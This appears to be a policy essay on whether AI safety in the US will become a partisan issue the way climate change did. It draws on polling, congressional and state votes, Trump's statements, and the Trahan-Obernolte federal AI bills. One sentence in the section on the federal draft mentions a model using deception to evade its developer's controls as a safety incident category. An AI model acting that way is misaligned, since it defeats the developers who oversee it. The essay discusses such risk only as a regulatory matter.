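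Democrats also talk most about the climate when they're trying to pass a law, so Republicans could be reacting to the law and not to the speaker. Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House* describes research that found Republicans' support for this spending fell when a Democrat became president, because they expected the government to go too far, and recovered under Republican presidents. In the table, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun dropped sharply after Obama took office, but it also fell under George W. Bush, from 49% to 42%, instead of recovering. Gallup asked about belief and not spending, so this isn't a perfect test.

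These explanations are compatible. A Republican could learn from Gore's speeches that climate change was a Democratic cause, and get reasons not to believe in it from a think tank. If Merkley and Stecula are right, campaigners who stay strictly neutral can still lose Republican support because a famous Democrat agrees with them.

### Did the split win more support or more laws?

Heninger looked for signs that partisan conflict drew public attention to environmental issues and found none. Support for environmental spending fell as the parties diverged, and agreement with four statements about global warming in Gallup's polls was roughly flat from 2001 to 2021.

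The earlier Gallup figures are less favorable to him, because polarization evidently didn't stop the public as a whole from becoming more convinced that warming had begun. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of all Americans who thought so rose from 48% to 61%, while the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 34. Belief then fell during the recession and had mostly recovered by 2016. It might have risen further without the partisan split, and people who believe in global warming don't necessarily want a law to limit it.

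Heninger also measured attention by counting phrases in books. "Acid rain," "deforestation" and "endangered species" all peaked in the early 1990s, about when the parties began to separate. Mentions of "acid rain" may have declined because the 1990 law greatly reduced the problem. Mentions of "climate change" leveled off in the 1990s and began rising again in the mid-2000s, when the issue was thoroughly partisan.

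In two 2011 polls from swing states, Democrats and Republicans who said they knew little about climate change had similar views. But among people with more education or knowledge, Democrats were more concerned and Republicans less. This is a worrying sign for campaigners who hope to keep AI risk bipartisan by explaining it better.

To count environmental laws, Heninger listed the major statutes named by two congressional research services, then added their important precursors and amendments from Wikipedia. Congress passed far more of them from the 1960s through the 1980s than before or since. Part of the drop after the 1980s was probably inevitable, because a country needs to set up its basic system of pollution control only once. Including amendments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The count also gives every law equal weight, however much pollution it prevents.

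Heninger's treaty evidence is mixed. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, and he says it refused to ratify four that the US signed between 1989 and 2001. But no president ever asked it to vote on one of those four, the Kyoto Protocol, and it approved another, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, in 1992, though Congress never passed the law needed to carry it out. In 2022, with the parties as divided as ever, the Senate voted 69 to 27 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that cuts a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Twenty-one Republicans supported it, and so did American manufacturers, who were ready to sell the replacements.

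The clearest harm from the split is unstable policy. Clinton signed Kyoto and George W. Bush abandoned it. Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Pew Research Center noted in 2026 that Trump's second administration had also weakened fuel efficiency standards and limits on power plant emissions. In January 2026 Trump announced that the US would leave the 1992 framework treaty too, even though it had bipartisan origins.

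The old bipartisan laws have held up better. Republicans have controlled Congress and the presidency several times since 1995 without repealing the Clean Air Act. Obama and Biden used powers that both parties had granted in that law to regulate greenhouse gases, which hardly anyone had in mind in 1970. AI has no comparable law, and if the parties divided before Congress passed one, a sympathetic president would have much less legal authority to act.

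### The Inflation Reduction Act

Heninger's essay on the effects of partisanship omits the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in US history. It passed without any Republican votes, by 220 to 207 in the House and 51 to 50 in the Senate, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. Official estimates put its energy and climate spending at about $370 billion over ten years, mostly in tax credits for clean power, electric cars and the factories that make them. Forecasters expected it to cut US emissions to about 40% below 2005 levels by 2030, compared with 25% to 30% without it.

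Congress passed nothing on the scale of the Inflation Reduction Act when the parties agreed about the environment. By 2022 Democratic voters and donors cared a great deal about the climate, which gave the party's leaders a reason to use their tiny majority to pass the law. It is good evidence for Oliver Kuperman's view that one supportive party is better than two indifferent ones.

From 1993 to 2022, Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for only three two-year periods. In each of them the House passed a major energy or climate measure: the BTU tax in 1993, a cap on emissions in 2009 and the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. Only the last became law, because the Senate rejected the tax and never voted on the cap.

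The way the law passed also limited what it could do. Democrats avoided the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement through a budget procedure called reconciliation, which covers only measures that mainly affect taxes or spending. They could pay companies to build wind farms, but they couldn't order power plants to stop emitting carbon dioxide. Congress could use reconciliation to fund an AI testing agency, but a licensing system for advanced AI would be regulation and would probably need 60 votes.

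Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of the law less than three years after Biden signed it. Their budget act passed the Senate by 51 to 50 in July 2025, again with the vice president breaking the tie.

| Part of the 2022 law | What the 2025 law did to it |
|---|---|
| Tax credits for buying electric cars | Ended them on September 30, 2025 |
| Tax credits for home solar panels and insulation | Ended them on December 31, 2025 |
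| Tax credits for wind and solar farms | Limited them to projects that start construction by July 4, 2026, or operate by the end of 2027 |
| Tax credits for batteries, nuclear and geothermal power | Kept them into the 2030s, with restrictions on Chinese involvement |
| Tax credits for capturing carbon dioxide | Kept them |
| Tax credits for making clean energy equipment | Kept most of them, but ended those for wind turbine parts early |
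| Fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations | Postponed it to 2034 |
| Grant programs | Took back much of the money not yet committed |

LCV says Republicans "gutted" the climate provisions. That is a fair description for wind, solar and electric cars, but less so for the rest. Much of what survived either had Republican support, as nuclear power did, or helped oil companies, as carbon capture does.

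Democrats had hoped the spending would protect the law, because much of it went to Republican districts. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of the energy credits. A year later, only two House Republicans voted against the budget act.

A repeal can't reverse everything the 2022 law achieved, since the solar farms and factories built in those three years are still there. An AI testing rule that lasted three years would leave much less behind. The government would know more about the models it had tested, but companies could release the next ones without any checks.

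### How unusual is the American divide?

Heninger's best evidence that the split was avoidable comes from abroad. Bell, Poushter and colleagues (2021), in *In Response to Climate Change*, surveyed 17 advanced economies for the Pew Research Center. In the US, 87% of liberals but only 28% of conservatives were concerned that climate change would harm them personally. These were the widest gaps between left and right:

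| Country | Gap in points | How voters elect the main chamber |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | Mostly plurality, one member per district |
| Australia | 41 | Ranked ballots, one member per district |
| Netherlands | 35 | Proportional |
| Canada | 30 | Plurality, one member per district |
| Sweden | 30 | Proportional |
| New Zealand | 23 | Mixed, with proportional results |

Heninger used another question from the same survey, on whether people would change how they live and work to help the climate. He counted seven places with no significant left-right gap, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. But Pew had data on ideology for only 14 of the 17 places surveyed, so three of his seven couldn't have shown a gap. On the question about personal harm, the left was more concerned in all 14.

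The gap was larger in the Netherlands, where more than a dozen parties sit in parliament, than in Canada, so the table doesn't support a simple rule that only two-party systems polarize. Fossil fuel production may matter as much as electoral rules. The US, Australia and Canada are all large producers, which fits the critic's theory of an unavoidable clash, but Sweden produces almost none and had the same gap as Canada.

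These gaps already existed in 2015, when Pew Research Center's *The U.S. isn't the only nation with big partisan divides* found party divisions on climate in Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain. Concern has since fallen among some right-wing voters. *Global climate change as a threat* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Poles on the right who called climate change a major threat had fallen from 63% to 40% in three years. In Germany, 25% of people with a favorable view of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) called climate change a major threat, compared with 78% of those with an unfavorable view.

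Heninger cited Britain as one of the countries where conservatives had continued to support environmentalism. University of Manchester's *Abandoning net zero could backfire on Labour, new research warns* now describes the cross-party consensus there as largely collapsed. The Conservative leader wants to repeal the country's main climate law, for reasons that Ward (2025) disputed in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Other countries may have delayed a partisan split like the American one more than they avoided it. The US was still far more divided in 2025, when 84% of liberals and 20% of conservatives called climate change a major threat. Pew Research Center found that American conservatives were less likely to say so than people on the right in any other high-income country it surveyed.

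Even if two-party systems don't create larger gaps, they can make a gap more damaging. Suppose 26% of voters firmly oppose climate laws. Under proportional representation, a party that wins all of them gets about 26% of the seats, and the other parties can govern without it. Germany's AfD is roughly in that position. It won 21% of the vote in 2025, and the other parties refused to form a government with it. With two equal parties, the same voters could make up 52% of one party's supporters, enough to choose its nominees, and that party would win about half of all elections.

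Proportional systems don't always keep such parties out. The Dutch far right, which opposes strict climate policy, came first in the 2023 election and joined the government. But it had to share power with three other parties, and the coalition kept the country's climate law. An American party that wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress has no coalition partners to restrain it, though the few members of its own party whose votes it needs can.

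American AI campaigners who rely on one party would have to pass their law while that party has full control, then hope the law survives the next change of government. Democrats can't win the presidency before November 2028, so their next period of full control can't begin before January 2029. The climate movement needed three such periods to pass one large law, and campaigners who expect the decisive years for AI to come in the next presidential term may get only one.

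## Is AI already dividing the parties?

American voters have begun to divide by party over AI, though more over whom to trust with it than over what the law should require. Among politicians, many of the sharpest disagreements are within each party. That could change, as it did with global warming, on which the parties also started close together.

### What voters disagree about

In a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap that month in the share who called AI's risks very serious.

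The gap is smaller when pollsters ask about safeguards. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that most Democrats and most Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found almost no difference between the parties on several proposals (Tech.co, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 2026). Another of the institute's polls found a wider gap (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*).

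| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The most advanced models should need a formal review before wide release | AI Policy Institute | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Congress should address loss of control | AI Policy Institute | 87% | 82% | 5 |
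| Nobody should build AI until it is controllable | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Safety tests before release should be mandatory | AI Policy Institute | 72% | 72% | 0 |

To see what these gaps mean, imagine a room with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. You ask each person one of these questions and guess that anyone who agrees is a Democrat and anyone who doesn't is a Republican:

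chance of guessing right = 50% + half the gap

If you guessed whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican from their answer about the speed of AI, you'd be right 61% of the time. If you used their answer about loss of control, you'd be right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. If you asked whether climate change is happening, you'd be right about 68% of the time. That estimate uses figures from *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow 2026), which reports that 92% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans said yes.

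The institute's questions probably make agreement look easier than it is. Few people would object to Congress "addressing" loss of control, but a Republican who says yes may still oppose a new agency with the power to stop a product. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) provides better evidence from surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, where large majorities in both parties wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

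An international treaty banning superintelligence could divide the parties more than domestic testing rules would. In a May 2026 poll described in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the US to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently.

In a 2025 survey reported in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. The researchers see no partisan divide, because party made no significant difference once they accounted for race, education, income, age, ideology and other characteristics. But Democrats and Republicans differ greatly in ideology, so accounting for it removes much of what people mean by a partisan divide. The 12-point gap better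 reflects what a politician will hear from each party's voters.

Democrats have also become more worried about AI's effects on the environment. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Democrats who were highly concerned rose from half to about two-thirds in the year to July 2026, compared with 4 in 10 Republicans. But most people in both parties would limit the number of new data centers.

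### Which party voters trust on AI

Pollsters got very different answers in September 2026 when they asked which party would handle AI better:

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | 40% | 42% | Not reported by Rothschild |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 29 | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |

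The Republicans' lead on AI in the Times/Siena poll was within the margin of error, but it stood out because Democrats led on every other issue, including the economy and immigration. Voters aged 18 to 29 preferred the Democrats on AI by 32 points, while those aged 45 to 64 preferred the Republicans by 15.

The results differ partly because the polls offered different choices. AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, which was the most common answer. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so some who had no real preference probably named a party anyway.

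That doesn't explain why Republicans led by 2 points in one poll and trailed by 13 in another two weeks later. President Trump publicly attacked fears about AI on September 14, probably after the Times and Siena had done most or all of their interviews. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on September 22, also found a significant advantage for Democrats. Trump's remarks may have reduced trust in his party somewhat, but these pollsters used different questions and samples. Testing this would require the same pollster to ask the same question before and after the remarks.

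Neither party has fully convinced its own supporters that it is better equipped to handle AI. In an AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their party was, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party trusted neither (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The partisan gap is much larger when a question names a politician. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 36 points, compared with 7 points on safety in the same poll. Another 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved. Among Republicans, 73% put safety first, but only 28% thought Trump did.

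A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center shows the same contrast. Majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. But 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, as The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reported. That 65-point gap was smaller than the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration.

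### How the gap has changed

In 2023, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. Pew Research Center's surveys, described in Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), show how that changed:

| Opinion | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
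|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| | 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |

On all three questions, Democrats became warier and Republicans less wary. The change was largest on the question about the government, where Republicans were 16 points warier than Democrats in 2024 but 13 points less wary in 2026. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Trump in 2026, so much of that change probably reflects who was in charge. In March 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States to do so.

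The change of president is a less obvious explanation for the growing partisan gap over AI companies, but several AI executives had drawn closer to Trump, and people may have judged the companies by that. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favorable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one.

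If these gaps depend mostly on who is president, some of them could shrink or reverse under a Democrat. If they depend on what Democrats and Republicans think of AI companies, they're more likely to last. Pew could help settle this by repeating its questions after the next change of president.

### Votes and bills in Congress and the states

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, but that margin probably overstates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would lose. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had offered the amendment to remove it after backing out of a compromise with Cruz. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, also a Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

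Six weeks earlier, the House had voted 215 to 214 for the budget bill, which contained the same moratorium. Every Democrat who voted opposed the bill and all but a few Republicans supported it. But the bill also covered taxes and health care, and the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she would have voted against it had she known it contained the moratorium. The parties therefore looked completely divided on the moratorium in the House vote and united in the later one, although few members had changed their minds in between.

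Events outside those votes are more informative. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, as had a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general. In December 2025, House Republican leaders gave up trying to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill after members of both parties objected. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, defended the states' right to make such laws.

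Republicans in Congress have also defied the White House on AI chips. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China, even though Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had criticized the bill. Many of these Republicans were worried about China's military rather than about losing control of AI, so their votes don't show whether they would support a licensing system for American companies.

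Sponsorship follows a similar pattern, with testing rules attracting sponsors from both parties and the most demanding proposal coming from the left. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on federal evaluation of advanced AI systems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the House draft that combined safety rules with preemption. The bill to ban superintelligence came from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat from Texas.

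Legislators often look for one partner from the other party so that they can call a bill bipartisan. Hawley's name on a bill shows only that one Republican supports it, and he disagrees with his party's leaders about technology companies more often than most Republican senators do. The number of Republican cosponsors, or a committee vote on the bill itself, would be better evidence of where the party stands.

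State legislators have had to vote on AI safety directly. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 in June 2025 and its Assembly by 119 to 22. Republicans held about a third of the seats in each chamber, so many of them must have voted for it. In Utah, a Republican, Doug Fiefia, sponsored the state's AI transparency bill. Their support shows that Republican politicians can back AI safety rules without giving up their party's other positions. But these Republicans had less to fear from regulating the largest AI companies than a Republican from Silicon Valley would, and New York Republicans, who are in the minority, have little influence over the national party.

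### Trump's changing statements

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump refused, arguing that it would give China an advantage. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Three weeks later, Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust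 regulations*, 2026).

Trump went from denying the danger to accepting that it needs managing, but he still opposed strong rules. What he said in November is compatible with a voluntary testing program or a law with weak requirements. Republicans in Congress can also support modest safeguards while saying they agree with the president.

The Republican Party was already divided between critics of the AI companies, such as Hawley and Steve Bannon, and politicians like Cruz, who wants to protect the companies from state regulation. Most Republican voters are closer to Hawley than to those who want the government to leave AI alone. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three-quarters favored either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow.

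Democrats have a similar problem. In September, Rothschild described them as stressing the urgency of AI without a unified plan. Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed want to ban superintelligence, but Leading the Future has also backed many Democrats. Democratic governors have often tried to satisfy both sides. In 2024, Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have held AI developers liable for catastrophes, then signed a milder transparency law a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York had the RAISE Act weakened before she signed it.

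Both parties are divided internally over AI, but in different ways. Democrats mostly disagree about how strictly to regulate AI companies, while some leading Republicans oppose regulating them much at all. If those Republicans prevail in their party, the two parties will disagree with each other about regulation, even if Democrats remain divided.

### Can a party leader change people's minds about AI rules?

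Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether a party leader's endorsement changes people's views on AI rules. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), in which researchers told some people about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively and others about Republican candidates doing so, to test whether people would excuse their own party or change their views on AI. One group of 1,477 people rated Republicans far more highly than Democrats, and 41% of them supported an immediate pause on the development, training and use of powerful AI.

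Learning that a party has misused AI is different from learning that its leader supports a law. A Republican who reads about a fake video might want stricter rules because of the video, whatever Trump thinks of those rules.

Research on other subjects suggests that Trump could change many Republicans' views on AI. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. They could do this honestly because he had taken both sides of many issues. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they heard he held, and those who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so.

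Researchers could now do the same with AI. They could show one group of Republicans Trump's remark that he doesn't mind guardrails and another his statement that he opposes robust regulation, then ask both about mandatory testing. A third group could read that a leading Democrat supports testing. If support were lower in that group, it would be evidence for the partisan backlash Seth Herd fears.

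So far there's little sign that Trump has turned Republicans against AI safety. *Trump and AI*, based on interviews that began the day after his "hoax" remark, found that most Republicans still put safety first. But two days may have been too short for many people to hear about the remark, and Republicans have less reason to follow him on a question about safety in general than on one about a law he has denounced.

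### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, holding office seems to affect politicians' views on AI regulation more than their party does. The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a government institute to test advanced models, but he said Britain wouldn't rush to regulate. Labour promised binding rules in opposition but held back once in government. Sunak's former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, signed ControlAI's statement.

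Labour ministers also rejected the superintelligence ban that one of their own MPs, Alex Sobel, introduced. Ministers, unlike MPs outside the government, have to answer for lost investment and for relations with Washington.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham called in November 2026 for humans to keep control of AI. The disagreement continued because he wants international principles before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The Conservatives could still make AI a party issue by opposing that law when it comes, as they eventually did with climate policy.

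The European Parliament, where no party group has a majority, approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, had led the Parliament's work on it. The law was more controversial than the margin suggests. Negotiators had already settled the hardest questions before the vote.

The most serious dispute over advanced AI was between governments. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed that companies building the most powerful general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Germany had a center-left coalition, France a centrist president, and Italy a right-wing government. France and Germany didn't want to burden their promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The German coalition disagreed about the final law, and its liberal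 digital minister, Volker Wissing, held out until early 2024.

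## How voter pressure shapes AI laws

Business usually gets the rules it wants on subjects voters ignore, according to the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands dealt with hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the second company's managers. Few voters cared, so politicians had little reason to master the subject. They relied on managers, who knew it well and lobbied hard, and the managers mostly got their way whichever party governed.

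Culpepper argues that business loses much of this advantage when the public starts paying attention, as happened with executive pay. Politicians who side with business then risk losing votes, and journalists start quoting other experts. If AI works the same way, campaigners might gain more by getting the public to argue about AI risk than by changing which party governs.

But public attention only pushes politicians to act, and what they do may not work. Bill Clinton campaigned against excessive executive pay in 1992, and the next year Congress stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million of a top executive's pay from their taxable income. The law exempted pay tied to performance, though hardly any of the voters who wanted a limit would have read that exemption. Companies shifted to stock options, and total pay soared during the 1990s stock boom.

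Companies can also keep some of their power when the public is paying attention to an issue. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that companies such as Amazon can count on support from customers who don't want to lose a convenient service. A chatbot user might vote to make data centers pay more for electricity but still object to a law that took the chatbot away.

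### Which laws politicians write

The House gave an early sign in 2026 that voter pressure leads to action on data centers' energy costs first. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, the House passed a bill on data centers' energy costs. It would require state regulators to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need, though regulators could reject it.

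State laws differ in the same way:

| Measure | What it requires | What led politicians to act |
|---|---|---|
| New York's data center order, 2026 | No large new data centers for a year | Anger about data centers |
| California's SB 243, 2025 | Companion chatbots must have a plan for users who mention suicide, and must remind children that they're talking to a machine | Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths |
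| California's SB 53, 2025 | The largest AI developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | An expert report that followed the veto of a stricter bill |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Much the same, with most incidents reported within 72 hours | Legislators' concern about catastrophes, then talks with the governor |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Legislators building on the California and New York laws |

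The first two rows cover harms that voters can see, and politicians could name the people they were helping. Governors also have direct power over land, taxes and electricity, which makes data centers easy for them to act against. Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro both grew more skeptical of data centers before the vote.

Voter pressure had much less to do with SB 53. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice, and the new law drew on their report. It mostly requires companies to do what the leading ones had already promised. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, approves of this light approach but notes that Elon Musk's company xAI meets the law's requirements with a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms.

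The RAISE Act fits Culpepper's theory better. The version that New York legislators passed almost unanimously would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. After the public votes, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes in talks that few voters followed. The changes removed the ban, which was the bill's strongest provision, and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

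These safety laws still go further than Culpepper's theory would predict for an issue that hardly anyone votes on. One reason may be that AI companies disagreed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the industry lacked the unity that the managers had on takeovers.

Child safety laws can help reduce AI risk by establishing that companies are liable for what their systems do. But a company can't pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. If it's worth $50 billion and its model causes $1 trillion in damage, 95% of the cost falls on other people, so even strict liability gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster.

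Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, said on the panel Mills covered that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control." That complaint is vaguer than the problems these laws address. A politician could respond to it with a data center moratorium or a testing law, but the moratorium is easier to explain.

The White House's plan for a national AI law also makes exceptions on the issues where voters are most vocal. According to Biometric Update, it would forbid states to regulate AI development but let them keep zoning rules for data centers and general laws that protect children. No comparable group of voters defends state rules on advanced models.

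### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

In June 2026 two members of the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed replacing those state rules with federal ones in a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April, moved her to support the bill, so she was responding more to what a model could do than to an election.

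Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and finds that it would have put much of their safety content into federal law. The largest developers would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks from both the models they release and those they use internally. They would also have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

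The federal draft would also require independent auditors to check the largest developers every six months. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. The federal draft would let the government license auditors, revoke their licenses and set conflict-of-interest rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, would leave its parent agency, gain regulatory powers and have funding of $100 million a year authorized.

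Some of the gaps mattered for AI risk in particular. Unlike the state laws, the draft didn't classify a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident. The draft also didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. The company could be fined for refusing an audit, but perhaps not for ignoring the result.

In return, the draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that technology companies praised the pause and consumer groups criticized it. States could still have regulated how people used AI, but they couldn't have required companies to test a model before releasing it.

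It was hard to say how many laws would disappear, because no existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating." Bullock thinks courts would look at a law's effect as well as its wording. California once banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, if a state banned companies from offering children a chatbot that discusses sex, and companies could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development.

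### Why safety groups refused

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the best-known AI safety group in Washington, ran ads against Trahan. Its president, Brad Carson, also leads Public First's Democratic super PAC. According to Leicht, the ads left out the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht thinks the safety groups had two reasons for this. They expected public concern to keep growing, so they thought they could get a better deal later. They had also committed to the broad coalition that stopped the 2025 moratorium on state laws, and most of the coalition's members would have rejected the trade.

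Voter pressure produced that coalition, and here it worked against a safety law. Democrats were divided too. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that wanted compromise and another that wanted sweeping rules, and the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment."

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. If models became far more dangerous by 2028, states would want stricter rules but the draft would forbid them, and Congress might leave its 2026 rules in place indefinitely.

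People who liked the bargain worried more about having no federal law. Bullock, who shares this worry, argues that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to manage a national security risk, and that it can't build up the expertise in a few months. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials were improvising with powers Congress had granted for other purposes. Bullock expects more of this if Congress does nothing.

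Leicht, who liked the draft, concedes that it was never likely to pass. He worries more that the attacks on Trahan will discourage other politicians from proposing compromises.

### The revised bill

On July 23, three members of Congress from each party, including Trahan and Obernolte, introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

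| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Who enforces it | A strengthened testing center | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Unclear | The government could halt its deployment |

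Critics came to view the bill more favorably. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Leicht thought it was worth fighting for. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called it a step in the right direction, with important issues still to settle.

Carson welcomed some changes but was not persuaded. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he says a market of auditors would take years to set up, while the state laws would lose their force immediately. Drafting problems might also extend preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers. Companies would still be the ones to decide initially whether a risky model was safe enough to release.

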